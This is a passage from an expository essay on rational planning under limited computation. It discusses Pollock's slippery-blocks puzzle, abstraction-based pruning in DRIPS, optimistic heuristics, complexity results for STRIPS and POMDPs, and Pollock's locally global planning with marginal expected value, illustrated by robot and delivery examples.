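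Choosing whole mappings avoids these failures, but there are k^n possible mappings from n possible inputs to k possible outputs. With two outputs, ten inputs give 1,024 mappings and twenty give about a million. A mapping from every possible input to an output is a universal plan, so Ginsberg's count applies when the inputs are reports on many on-off features.

A designer can compare fewer mappings if she knows which answers affect each other. Suppose twenty inputs fall into ten pairs, the two answers in each pair must be coordinated, and the payoffs from different pairs add up. She can then choose the best mapping for each pair separately, comparing 4 mappings for each pair, or 40 in all, instead of 1,048,576.

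## Proving a plan best without listing the others

Splitting the copies' inputs into pairs leaves far fewer mappings to compare, but the designer still has to examine every mapping for each pair. An agent can sometimes avoid even this by proving that no plan can be worth more than a certain amount, then finding a plan worth that much. That plan must be best, even though the agent has examined hardly any of the others.

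### The slippery blocks

In Pollock's puzzle about greasy blocks, we can prove a plan best without listing the others. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the player gets $100 for every block removed. Each block has a 0.5 chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a dry block on the first try, but each try at a greasy one works only a tenth of the time. The player has 300 turns, and on each turn can push a button or do nothing. Between turns, the player may pay $1 to look at the table to see which blocks are left, though not which are greasy.

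The best plan is to push each button once and never look. Pollock doesn't prove this, but there is a short proof. The first push on a button succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth

0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53.

If the block is still there after the first push, it must be greasy, because the arm never fails with a dry one. A second push on the same button is then worth 0.1 × $100 − $2 = $8. If the block has gone, a second push loses $2. A repeat is therefore worth at most $8, and looking earns nothing by itself. Since none of the 300 chances can add more than $53, no policy can be worth more than 300 × $53 = $15,900, which is exactly what pushing each button once is worth.

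This proof assumes that the result for one block gives no information about the others. If the blocks came from the same batch, they might all be greasy or all be dry, and a player who had seen several successes would value the next first push at more than 53. The best plan would still be the same. Suppose the player knew which g blocks were greasy. Removing a dry block is worth 98, which the player can do at most 300 − g times, and every other push is worth at most 8. The total is therefore at most 98(300 − g) + 8g, and pushing each button once reaches that limit. Since even full knowledge of the grease would not improve the plan, the player has no reason to pay for a look.

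An agent can work out what this plan is worth by considering only the situations the plan could lead to, as Pollock suggests, but that doesn't show that no other plan is worth more. The limit of 15,900 does show this, because it applies to every policy, including those in which the agent looks at the table and reacts to what it sees. The puzzle therefore supports Pollock's view that agents don't need universal plans, but it weakens his secondary objection to the simple rule, that real agents can't be expected to find a best plan even when one exists.

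A similar argument can show that a plan is nearly best. Suppose the player has 400 chances. The extra 100 are worth at most $8 each, so the limit is $15,900 + $800 = $16,700. The player could push every button once, pay $1 to look, and use the other chances on 100 of the remaining blocks. If the blocks are greasy independently of each other, 135 will remain on average, and almost certainly at least 100. This plan is therefore worth about $16,699. Any better plan could gain only about $1 more, so there is little reason to look for one.

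Pollock adapted the puzzle from a problem devised by Nicholas Kushmerick, Steve Hanks and Daniel Weld. Their planner, described in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (1994), looked for a plan with a high enough chance of success, not the best one. Most of the planners Pollock surveyed could not even represent the puzzle, but his survey is more than twenty years old, so it is not evidence about current programs.

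### Discarding plans in groups

Most problems don't have such a simple limit. A more general method is to group similar plans under an abstract plan, which leaves some details open, and to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the value of the plans in each group. If one group's upper bound is below another group's lower bound, the agent can discard the entire first group.

Suppose the truck has to deliver gold worth 50 and can take a mountain road or a coast road. Each road has 12 detailed plans, which differ in such things as when the truck leaves and where it refuels.

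| Abstract plan | Detailed plans | Chance of arriving | Cost | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain road | 12 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 to 9 | 16 | 30 |
| Coast road | 12 | 0.9 to 0.95 | 8 to 12 | 33 | 39.5 |
| Coast road, morning | 6 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 8 to 9 | 37.5 | 39.5 |
| Coast road, evening | 6 | 0.9 to 0.92 | 10 to 12 | 33 | 36 |

Each floor combines the lowest chance with the highest cost, so the mountain road's floor is 0.5 × 50 − 9 = 16. Each ceiling combines the highest chance with the lowest cost, so the mountain road's ceiling is 0.7 × 50 − 5 = 30. That is below the coast road's floor of 33, so the agent discards all the mountain plans. It then divides the coast plans by time of day and discards the evening ones, because their ceiling of 36 is below the morning plans' floor of 37.5. Finally, it evaluates the six morning plans one by one. In total, the agent evaluates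 four groups and six detailed plans, instead of all 24 plans.

Perhaps no mountain plan has both the best chance and the lowest cost, in which case they are all worth less than 30. A ceiling that is too high can cause extra work, but it can't make the agent discard the best plan. But wide intervals save the agent less work. If one coast plan used a toll road and cost 16, the floor for the coast road would fall to 29. The agent then couldn't discard the mountain road until it had separated the toll-road plan from the other coast plans.

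Haddawy, Doan and Goodwin (1995), in *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe DRIPS, a planning program that uses this method. DRIPS starts with a single abstract plan that covers every possibility. It replaces one of the plan's abstract acts with more specific versions, calculates an interval for each resulting plan, and discards any plan whose ceiling is below another's floor. It then repeats these steps on the abstract plan with the highest ceiling, since that plan might contain the best one and the program would have to break it down eventually. When no abstract plans are left, the remaining plans are the best ones.

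Haddawy and colleagues tested DRIPS on a medical problem. Doctors who suspect a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg have to decide which tests to order, how long to wait between them, and when to give drugs that prevent clotting. With up to four tests and three waits of a week, the model contained 6,206 detailed plans. The researchers scored each plan by adding the costs of tests and treatment to the costs of the patient's final condition, including a dollar figure for a death.

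DRIPS evaluated 655 plans, counting abstract and detailed ones, about 89% fewer than the full list. Haddawy and colleagues used a separate program that evaluates decision trees to confirm that DRIPS had found the best plan for every version of the scoring they tried. Their results differed from those of the published study that had supplied the data, which led them to find an error in that study. They also compared DRIPS with branch and bound, a standard method that uses bounds to discard branches of a decision tree. In the most favourable cases, DRIPS used 15% of the time and 4.4% of the memory that branch and bound needed. On another problem, about foot infections in diabetic patients, DRIPS evaluated 13 of 258 plans.

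These savings depend partly on the designer, who has to supply the groups. Haddawy and colleagues found it easy to group the medical plans but "rather laborious" to describe the abstract acts. On the largest version of the problem, the program was much slower when it always filled in details starting with the first abstract act in a plan than when it followed priorities set by the designer. A designer who doesn't yet know which acts have similar effects will probably get wide intervals and discard few plans.

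### Optimistic estimates

A program that looks for the shortest route can use the same idea with distances. Geffner's *Selecting Actions and Making Decisions* gives the example of finding the shortest road from Los Angeles to New York. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, explores cities in order of their distance from the start, so before it reaches New York it finds the shortest route to Mexico City, which people planning the trip would never consider.

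The program can avoid this detour by adding up, for each city, the distance travelled to reach it and the straight-line distance from there to New York. A road can't be shorter than a straight line, so the sum is never more than the length of the best route through that city. For Mexico City, the sum is over 3,600 miles, while the direct drive to New York is about 2,800. The program can therefore ignore every route through Mexico City without working any of them out.

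Optimistic estimates can save a lot of work. A Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10^19 configurations, and Geffner reports that programs had found shortest solutions when computers could explore only about 10^10 states. He also explains that a program can produce its own estimates by solving an easier version of the problem. For example, a robot whose battery never ran down could finish its errands at least as fast as the real robot, so its best time is an optimistic estimate. But the easier problem may still be hard to solve exactly. If the program uses a rough solution instead, its estimate may be too high, and it may miss the best plan.

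Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe later combined such estimates with abstract plans. In their method, a high-level act such as "leave the room" can end in several different states, and the agent chooses which one. They call this approach "angelic" because the choice belongs to the agent and not to an opponent. The program has two descriptions of each high-level act:

- The optimistic description includes every state the act can reach, and perhaps some it can't, with costs that are never too high.
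- The pessimistic description includes only states the act can certainly reach, with costs that are never too low.

The program chains these descriptions together to get lower and upper limits on the cost of a whole high-level plan. It can sometimes prove that a plan will reach the goal, or that it can't, before working out any detailed steps.

In the earlier example of the robot with two doors, the near door is 3 steps away and the far door is 5. Suppose the program estimates optimistically that the goal is at least 8 steps beyond the near door, and pessimistically that it is at most 4 steps beyond the far door. Using the near door then takes at least 11 steps, and using the far door takes at most 9. The program chooses the far door without working out the route from the near one.

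Marthi, Russell and Wolfe's planning program, Angelic Hierarchical A*, returns a plan that is provably the best of those its hierarchy of acts can produce. If the designer forgot to include an act, such as going through a particular door, the proof doesn't cover plans that use it.

### Settling the tightest constraints first

An agent can also discard many plans at once by starting with the decision that has the fewest workable options. Suppose the office robot has to copy a contract and get the director's signature. It could do this in any of 16 half-hour slots, using any of 5 copiers and 4 routes, for 320 combinations. If the director is available only at 11:00, settling the time first leaves 20. If only one copier can handle the size of paper, settling the copier next leaves only the 4 routes to compare. If the robot had started with the routes, it would have compared them for many times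 and copiers it couldn't use.

Ruling out plans in groups is a proof as long as the constraints are strict. If the director is away at 14:00, that one fact rules out all 20 plans that need the director's signature then. Timetabling programs often use the same approach, starting with the class that has the fewest possible slots.

People also use a looser version, settling the most important question first and then choosing whatever is convenient for the rest. This can miss the best plan. Suppose the director could sign at 11:00 or 11:30, and the earlier time is worth 2 more. The robot settles on 11:00, then finds that someone else has booked the copier until 11:15. Making other arrangements lowers the plan's value by 5, so the robot should have chosen 11:30. Settling the time first is safe only if the robot can show that the later choices won't make a difference of more than 2.

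### The hardest problems

If most computer scientists are right about what computers can do, these methods can't be fast on every problem. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of their description. A problem is in P if a program can solve every case in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, and in PSPACE if a program can solve it with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. The complete problems for a class are the hardest ones in it. Researchers generally expect NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems to take exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved this.

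In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied planning without uncertainty. STRIPS is a notation that describes the world by a list of conditions, each true or false. Each act has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can act, and effects, which change some of the conditions. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each act has at most two preconditions and two effects. Deciding whether a plan with at most k acts reaches the goal is also PSPACE-complete. To prove that a plan is the shortest, an agent has to answer this second question with k set to one less than the plan's length, and show that no such plan exists.

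A program can solve such a problem with little memory but a great deal of time. To find out whether 1,024 acts or fewer can reach the goal, the program tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether each half can be completed in 512 acts or fewer. It checks each half by splitting it in the same way, and after ten halvings it only has to check single acts. It stores at most about ten halfway points at once, but it may have to try an enormous number of them.

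Bylander found fast methods for only a few restricted kinds of problem, such as planning with acts that have no preconditions. Even there, checking whether a plan exists is fast, but finding a shortest one is NP-complete if each act may have two effects. Requiring the best plan can therefore make an easy problem hard. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* that nobody yet knows whether planning is NP-complete when each act has just one precondition and one effect.

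Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis covered planning under uncertainty in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. They classified the problem of finding a best policy by what the agent can observe:

| What the agent can observe | Difficulty of finding a best policy |
|---|---|
| The full state | P-complete |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete |

The first row includes problems that backward induction can solve, but the work grows with the number of states, which doubles with each condition added to a list like Bylander's. For partly observed problems, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that an agent probably couldn't follow a best policy efficiently even after unlimited preparation.

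Accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of partially observable problems, fast methods are unlikely to guarantee a policy whose value is within a fixed amount or factor of the best.

All these results concern the worst case. They imply that any method will probably be slow on some problems, but not necessarily on the ones a particular agent meets. For example, the slippery blocks are a partly observed problem that can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic. A designer therefore learns more by testing a planner on typical tasks than by finding the general problem's complexity class.

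When a problem has no fixed end, no program, however long it runs, can always decide whether some plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon prove this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999). A later journal article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, applies the result to agents that have only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed time limit. The result does not affect the slippery blocks, because the player has only 300 chances.

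Madani and colleagues obtain the same result when the agent discounts later rewards, and they extend it to approximation problems. But an agent that discounts can still, in principle, get as close as it likes to the best value. Suppose a robot can earn at most 5 a day and counts each day's earnings 0.99 times as much as the previous day's. Everything it earns after the first 620 days is worth less than 1 today, so a best policy for those 620 days is within 1 of the best possible. Finding that policy is a finite task, though it could take far too long. But no program can always tell whether the best possible value is just above a threshold or exactly equal to it.

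### Open worlds

Pollock argues that an agent in the real world could never know that it had found a best plan. Such an agent needs at least the full resources of first-order logic to reason about its surroundings, and it must often draw conclusions that it may later withdraw. No procedure can work through all the consequences of such reasoning and then stop. The agent therefore never finishes considering every possibility, and until it did, it couldn't recognize a best plan even if one existed.

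Pollock means this result to apply to ordinary decisions in an open world, not just to worst cases. But it is too strong as stated, because an agent can prove one conclusion without finishing all its reasoning. Once the player has the proof about the blocks, thinking more about which buttons to push can't improve the plan.

However, more thought may show that one of the assumptions was wrong. Suppose the player notices a machine that will clean all 300 blocks for $1,000. Each push is then worth 98, so the player can clean the blocks and push every button for 300 × 98 − 1,000 = 28,400, far above the supposed limit of 15,900. The arithmetic was correct, but the proof showed only that the plan was best among those the puzzle allowed. Pollock is right that an agent in the real world can't be sure it has listed everything it could do.

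Open worlds also make it harder to discard groups of plans. If useful errands never run out, the value of the abstract plan "go to office 2, then do whatever else is useful" may have no upper bound. Even if the errands are worth at most 100 in total, plans that start with office 1 are worth between 10 and 110, and plans that start with office 2 are worth between 8 and 108. These intervals overlap almost completely, so the robot can't discard either group.

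The robot can do better by finding a limit on how much the two choices differ in value. In any plan that includes the delivery to office 2, replacing that delivery with the one to office 1 makes the delivery itself worth 2 more. If the robot can show that the change never lowers the value of the rest of the plan by more than 1, the new plan is always better by at least 1. No best plan can then include the delivery to office 2, so the robot can rule it out without knowing what its later errands will be. It can do so even if there is no best plan, because every plan that includes office 2 is worse than the matching plan with office 1.

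The argument fails if the charging station is next to office 2, as in the earlier example. The robot can use such proofs only if its designer gives it reliable limits on how much one choice can affect the others. For example, the designer might specify that both deliveries use about the same amount of battery and end within a minute's walk of each other.

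## Improving one overall plan step by step

An agent in an open world can sometimes rule out a plan, but it can rarely prove that a plan is best. Pollock's own repair, locally global planning, doesn't require such proof. The agent keeps one overall plan, considers changes to it, and accepts any that improve it.

### The master plan

Pollock begins with an agent that has adopted no plans and has just thought of one. Its only alternative is to do nothing, so it should adopt the plan if that is better. An agent that already has plans faces a harder question, because old and new plans affect each other. Recharging a battery is worth little if the agent already plans to replace the battery soon. Moving a load by truck costs more if an earlier plan leaves the truck across town. A new plan can also ruin an old one, which the agent won't notice if it calculates only what the new plan is worth.

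Pollock therefore evaluates all the agent's plans together, as a master plan formed by merging every local plan the agent has adopted but not yet carried out.

A master plan is far smaller than a universal plan. If an agent has adopted 30 local plans, each with ten instructions of the form "if C is true, do A", its master plan contains 300 instructions. A universal plan for the same 300 conditions, if they are independent, contains 2^300 instructions. The master plan has no instruction for situations that no local plan covers.

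The overall plan can still be large. In *Locally Global Planning*, Pollock (2000) imagines an agent with 1,000 local plans of ten steps each, or 10,000 steps. The best planning program he knew of could find a plan of 105 steps in a world with 10^16 states, about the number that 53 on-off features produce. If he had to plan everything together, Pollock remarks, he would have to replan his entire life to make a sandwich for lunch. No agent could plan 10,000 steps at once, so it has to make small plans as goals arise and merge them.

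### Marginal expected value

Let M be the master plan, C a change to it, and MΔC the master plan after the change. The marginal expected value of the change is

MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M).

Pollock's rule is that it is rational to make a change if and only if its marginal expected value is positive.

A change to the overall plan can delete plans as well as add them. In Pollock's example, a robot truck plans to fill up at one petrol station and then learns that another is cheaper. Suppose filling up is worth 20 at the first station and 23 at the second, and a visit with a full tank wastes 4. Visiting both is worth at most 23 − 4 = 19, which is less than 20, so the truck should not add the second visit while keeping the first. Replacing the first visit with the second is worth 23, for a marginal value of 23 − 20 = 3.

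The agent may also have to add several plans at once. Suppose the agent with the gold and the silver has adopted the joint trip, worth 67. Replacing it with a trip for the gold alone gives 45, and with a trip for the silver alone 35, so either change makes the master plan worse. Replacing it with both single trips gives 80. An agent that could add only one plan at a time would never give up the joint trip.

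Pollock doesn't ask the agent to find the best master plan. If a master plan leaves some choice open, the agent can probably improve it by making that choice, so the best plan would probably have to be a universal plan. The agent might also keep finding better plans without limit as it reasons further.

The agent can now adopt plans despite the extension argument. The office robot can start with an empty master plan and adopt the delivery to office 1 because it is worth 10 and the empty plan is worth 0, even though a competing plan is worth 13.

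### A process with no end

Pollock's procedure is a loop:

1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Choose a possible change.
3. Try to calculate its marginal expected value.
4. If the value is positive, make the change.
5. Return to step 2.

When the agent has to act, it follows its current master plan. Every decision to adopt a plan is defeasible, meaning the agent may reasonably make it now and withdraw it later if it finds a reason to. Pollock calls such a program an evolutionary planner. An optimizing planner, by contrast, searches for the best answer, returns it and stops.

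The procedure resembles satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1955. As Pollock describes it, a satisficing agent sets a threshold and accepts a plan that reaches it. Suppose the office robot thinks first of office 2, worth 8, and later of office 1, worth 10. With a threshold of 7, it accepts office 2 and stays with it. With a threshold of 12, it rejects both offices and nobody gets the document. Pollock's agent instead adopts office 2 because that is better than doing nothing, then switches to office 1 when it thinks of it.

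Morton still finds something like satisficing in Pollock's book. A person's outline plan for a large part of life is too vague to evaluate precisely, so on Pollock's account she keeps it as long as it seems likely to give good enough results. She calculates carefully when making small plans, but much less when setting her overall direction. Morton thinks this may often be a good style of planning, but he finds no argument that it strikes the right balance, since efficient parts may not combine into an efficient whole. For example, a rover could improve its route to a crater every day without evaluating whether the crater is worth visiting.

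### Four assumptions

Pollock expects the loop to produce better and better master plans if four things are normally true:

- The agent's first, crude local plans have positive expected values.
- Two merged plans are worth the sum of what each is worth alone.
- The agent can discover the exceptions to this with a feasible amount of reasoning.
- It can often repair the damage without planning again from scratch.

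He defends the first assumption by describing how an agent finds plans. The agent starts from a goal, asks what would achieve it, and works back through the necessary conditions until it reaches ones that already hold. If the agent keeps track of drawbacks, a plan that achieves something valuable will usually be worth having, unlike one put together at random.

Some useful plans serve goals the agent doesn't have yet. Pollock's example is a traveller who carries a gun through tiger country. He will want to escape from a tiger only if he meets one, so he should multiply the value of escaping by the chance of meeting one. If that chance is 0.02 and escaping is worth 1,000, the goal is worth 20 for now. If the gun would save him four times out of five and carrying it has a disvalue of 5, taking it is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11.

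Pollock wants a robot to form a new goal each time its fuel gets low. If the robot instead had the permanent goal of never running out of fuel, running out once would make that goal unattainable forever, and the robot would have no reason to avoid running out again.

The second assumption matters most, because it lets the agent evaluate a ten-step plan without recalculating a 10,000-step one. If P is the new plan, the agent presumes that

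EV(M + P) = EV(M) + EV(P).

This holds if the rest of the master plan changes neither the probabilities nor the values that went into EV(P). Pollock argues that an agent may presume both. Unless it has a reason to think otherwise, it should expect an additional fact R to leave the probability of P given Q unchanged, so that prob(P/Q & R) = prob(P/Q). (In this formula, P is a possible fact and not a plan.) He defines the value that a state of affairs S adds in circumstances C as

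U(S/C) = U(S & C) − U(C),

and holds that an agent should presume this equals U(S). He derives this from a presumption that one thing does not cause another, together with the view that a valuable state of affairs causes a certain amount of value to exist. There are exceptions, of course. One of his is a dish of vanilla ice cream, which is worth much less after a dill pickle.

Pollock adds that if values changed too often with context, nobody could work out the value of complex situations. This shows that agents need the presumption, but not that it is true. A presumption that is safe for two plans can also be unsafe for a whole master plan. If a new plan has an independent 0.001 chance of interfering with each of 1,000 adopted plans, the chance that it interferes with at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63.

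The sum will probably be too high, because a robot's plans all draw on the same battery and working day, and so are likely to hinder each other more often than they help. The sum might still be a good estimate if the helpful and harmful effects balanced out.

Pollock proposes keeping the presumption and looking for exceptions. The agent adds up the values of its local plans unless it finds some that interact, in which case it evaluates those together and adds the rest as before. For example, the robot initially estimates that delivering to office 2, recharging and refilling the paper trays are worth 8 + 5 + 4 = 17. If it learns that the charging station is next to office 2, it evaluates the delivery and the recharge together at 17 instead of 13, then adds 4 for the trays to get 21.

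Pollock lists several ways in which plans can interact:

- One plan makes it less likely that a step in the other will work.
- One plan lowers the value of what the other would achieve.
- One plan raises the other's costs.
- The plans share a step, so the agent pays for it only once.

To find harmful interactions, the agent asks what would make a step in the new plan less likely to work, then checks whether anything in the master plan would cause it. Pollock says it remains to be seen whether a program can do this efficiently. Comparing plans in pairs is not enough to find every conflict. If three errands each use 40% of the battery, a robot can do any two but not all three. A running total of battery use would reveal the problem.

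For the fourth assumption, Pollock relies on repairs that existing planning programs made. The agent can change the order of the steps or add a step that prevents the harm. If neither works, it can drop a plan and look for another way to achieve its goal. Morton acknowledges that Pollock argues for expecting small plans to combine well, but he foresees many exceptions. Morton thinks the hard question is whether this compromise produces more bad results than other compromises would.

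### Good errands that carry bad changes

Pollock's rule approves some changes that make little sense, even when all the calculations are correct. Suppose the office robot's master plan is to make a delivery worth 10 to office 1.

| Change | Value of the new master plan | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to office 2 | 8 | −2 |
| Switch to office 2 and recharge | 13 | +3 |
| Recharge | 15 | +5 |

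Under the rule, the second change is rational, although the robot would do better to keep its plan and recharge. If it notices in time, it can gain 2 points by switching back to office 1. But if it has already handed over the copy at office 2, it has permanently lost those 2 points.

The loss can be much larger. A robot that has planned a medicine delivery worth 50 could drop it and take on eleven errands worth 5 each. The change has a marginal value of 55 − 50 = 5, so the rule approves it even if the robot has time for the delivery and all eleven errands. As in the extension argument, the value of an unrelated addition outweighs the loss from a bad choice.

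One reply is that the agent should rank the changes it knows about. Pollock says that when an agent is choosing which of two local plans to add, the better plan is the one that adds more value. If the robot also ranks deletions and combined changes this way, it chooses the recharge, because that adds more value (5 rather than 3). The agent is again comparing competitors, but only those it has thought of, as in Weirich's rule about salient options.

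Ranking doesn't solve the problem, because a larger bundle can still rank first. Suppose the robot has thought of only two changes. It could recharge, for a gain of 5, or it could switch to office 2, recharge and refill the paper trays, for a gain of 7. It chooses the larger bundle and so goes to the wrong office.

A designer could add a test that Pollock does not propose: before the agent makes a change, it checks whether leaving out part of the change would be better. Switching to office 2 and recharging has three parts, which gives eight versions:

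| Drop office 1 | Add office 2 | Add recharge | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| No | No | Yes | 15 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |

The best version only adds the recharge, so the robot makes that change and keeps its delivery to office 1. The truck's change passes the test because dropping the joint trip and adding both single trips gives 80, while leaving out either single trip gives 45 or less. Keeping the joint trip leaves nothing for any other trip to carry. The test therefore separates plans that depend on each other from plans that are merely grouped together. But a change with ten parts has 1,024 versions, so the test is practical only for small changes.

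Pollock's suggestions for finding changes would keep the changes small. The agent starts with one new local plan and then considers altering or deleting the adopted plans that interfere with it. Recharging doesn't interfere with delivering to office 1, so the robot has no reason to propose dropping that delivery.

The same method could miss the two-trip plan. An agent that starts with a plan for the gold alone finds that it conflicts with the joint trip and that replacing the joint trip with it lowers the value to 45. To find the better plan, the agent has to notice that the silver would be left behind and make another plan to get it. Pollock allows for this when he says that an agent that rejects a plan must look for other ways to achieve its goals. If the agent adds extra plans only for goals that a deletion leaves unserved, it will find the two-trip plan without considering the bad change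 for the office robot.

This protection comes from how the agent finds changes, not from the rule itself. A change may need a positive marginal value to be rational, but that alone is not enough.

### What a plan with gaps is worth

A master plan usually leaves many details open, so its value may depend on decisions the agent hasn't made. For example, the delivery vehicle might choose a charging station before it decides whether to recharge or deliver first.

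| Station | Recharge first | Deliver first | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, across town | 12 | 17 | 14.5 | 12 |
| Expensive, nearby | 18 | 4 | 11 | 4 |

In 2000, Pollock valued a plan that leaves the order of its steps open by averaging the values of the possible orders, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow each. In *Against Optimality*, he uses the lowest of those values instead. Both methods favour the cheap station here (the averages assume that each order is equally likely). But if the vehicle will later choose the better order, it should pick the nearby station, as before.

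Pollock also says that an agent that discovers a worse order should rule it out. The vehicle gets the right answer if it rules out the worse order for both stations before comparing them, but then it has filled the gap before making the comparison.

Agents often lack the information to fill a gap in a plan before judging it. Pollock's *OSCAR* gives the example of agreeing to meet a friend's flight some time on Thursday afternoon, before the friend has bought a ticket. The agent can still judge the plan from general experience of how such plans work out.

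Leaving details open can even make a plan better. Pollock points out that an agent can be more confident of driving across town somehow than of doing so by a particular route. Suppose there are three routes, each independently open with probability 0.7. The probability that at least one is open is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. If the delivery is worth 50, committing to one route has an expected value of 35, while keeping all three available has an expected value of about 48.7, before subtracting anything for detours. Pollock leaves to further work the question of how an agent should evaluate a master plan at several levels of detail.

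So a plan with gaps can have a definite expected value if the agent can forecast how well it will fill those gaps, a forecast called a continuation value.

Unscheduled time in the master plan is a bigger problem. Suppose the office robot starts the day with no plans and could go to the depot for the overhaul, which is worth 9 and takes all day. The trip's marginal value is 9, so under Pollock's rule the robot would go. But if new requests usually bring in 15 over a day, the robot should stay at the office.

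Let W(M) be the value the agent can expect from plans it will add to M later. A change improves the agent's prospects only if

EV(MΔC) + W(MΔC) > EV(M) + W(M).

The overhaul gives 9 + 0 = 9, and staying gives 0 + 15 = 15. Pollock's rule leaves out W, so it is reliable only when a change has little effect on what the agent can do later. He could reply that the robot may drop the overhaul when a request arrives, but by then the robot may be at the depot. A simple remedy is to set a minimum value per hour for plans. If requests are worth 15 over an eight-hour day, a plan should be worth at least 1.9 for each hour it takes.

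### Finding changes and deciding when to act

Pollock's loop does not specify how the agent chooses which changes to consider. He thinks a complete theory must explain how, but that the best method may differ between agents. He favours working back from goals because the faster planning programs of his time assumed complete knowledge of the relevant facts. To plan how to adopt a kitten, such a program would have needed information about every kitten in the world.

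The rule doesn't require the agent to look hard for changes, either. An agent that never thinks of making two trips can keep the joint trip, worth 67, without breaking the rule.

The step-by-step approach also includes no rule for when to stop thinking and act. A deadline, if there is one, settles this. If the value of acting just declines slowly, the agent has to compare starting now with starting later. Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, argues that the schedule is part of a plan because it can greatly affect the plan's expected value. But the value of starting later depends partly on what the agent would think of in the meantime, which the agent would also have to forecast.

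A designer can reduce the harm by having the robot begin with steps it will need in any case. The office robot has to copy the document whichever office it chooses, so it can do that while it decides. It should be more careful about handing over the copy, since it can't undo that step.

Errors in the estimates cause another difficulty. Suppose two plans are equally good, but each new estimate of either plan's value can be wrong by up to 1. The robot may keep finding that the other plan looks better and turn around in the corridor each time. Its designer could account for what the robot loses by switching and require a marginal value of more than 2 before it switches. But that threshold would also prevent the robot from switching from office 2 to office 1 for a gain of exactly 2.

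Morton also worries about the mistakes people make when they follow complicated procedures. He suspects that methods requiring less memory and calculation tend to be harder to follow correctly.

### What OSCAR could do

Pollock intended OSCAR to become the reasoning part of an artificial person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project*. Its core was a working program for defeasible reasoning, which drew conclusions from the arguments it had constructed so far and withdrew them if it later found defeating arguments.

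He also built a planner within OSCAR. In one of his examples, Horatio is in a library and wants to know Beethoven's birthday and the time. The planner works out separately that he can ask the librarian and that he can go to a clock and read it. It presumes that the two plans are compatible and merges them. But going to the clock takes Horatio out of the library, and he has to be there to ask the librarian. The planner therefore adds the condition that he asks the librarian first.

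An agent that presumes its plans are compatible can start acting before it has finished looking for conflicts. Pollock thinks that in a complicated world it may never finish. The planner could also look for missing information while it planned, but it was about ten times slower than a comparable conventional program.

Locally global planning requires much more. According to Grantome, a website about research funding, Pollock's grant project aimed to develop a decision-theoretic planner within OSCAR. In *Against Optimality*, which acknowledges the grant, he wrote that he was not yet ready to implement one because building it too early would obscure the theoretical problems. Pollock's *Publications* (2013) lists the planner that reasons about goals but describes the decision-theoretic one as still underway.

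| Part of the loop | What OSCAR's planner did | What a builder would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes | Worked back from given goals | Deletions, replacement plans, and plans for goals that may arise |
| Evaluating them | Checked whether a plan would achieve its goal | Expected values, and a price for time and other resources |
| Finding interference | Looked for steps that undo a condition another step needs | Effects on probabilities, values and costs |
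| Repairing it | Changed the order of steps | Protective steps, and a way to decide which plan to drop |
| Acting | Left this for later work | A schedule, a point at which to stop thinking, and a margin for switching plans |

The probabilities may be the hardest of these to supply. Pollock calculates that a complete set of probabilities for 300 simple facts would contain about 10^90 independent numbers. An agent will know very few of them and must usually presume that the facts it has no information about make no difference. The second planning assumption relies on the same presumption. If that presumption is wrong, the agent may misjudge both the value of each plan and the value of its plans together.

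## Choosing the way of deciding instead of the plan

Locally global planning specifies which changes improve an agent's plans, but not how hard the agent should look for them or when it should stop. In another kind of repair, someone chooses a good decision procedure instead of a plan, and the agent carries out whatever plans the procedure produces. Whether this repairs the simple rule or replaces it depends on what a theory of rational choice is supposed to do.

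### Standards and procedures

Pollock rejects any theory that requires real agents to do the impossible. Critics of act utilitarianism, the form of act consequentialism that counts only wellbeing, similarly object that nobody can apply its test in practice. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) replies that such objections fail because the critics don't sharply separate what makes an act right from the procedure for deciding how to act.

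The distinction between a test for the best choice and a method of choosing is familiar outside ethics. The best investment is the one that will earn the most, but a saver who tries to pick it may do worse than one who buys a little of everything. Similarly, a person can accept consequences as the test of right acts without using them as the everyday method of choosing, although *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* notes that the simplest version of act consequentialism uses them as both.

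A defender of the simple rule can likewise say that a choice is right if it belongs to the best universal plan, and let agents look for such choices however they like. Weirich is willing to let limited agents settle for improvements, which fits this view.

If a theory only has to supply a standard, it can survive Pollock's complaint that nobody can find the best universal plan. The extension argument is also much weaker, because it applies to local plans. The procedure is then what needs repair. Filtering options, choosing among salient ones and improving a master plan are rival methods, and a designer can compare them by how well they perform. Pollock, however, thinks a theory has to guide the agent. If he is right, the three are rival theories of rationality, and the best universal plan has no role.

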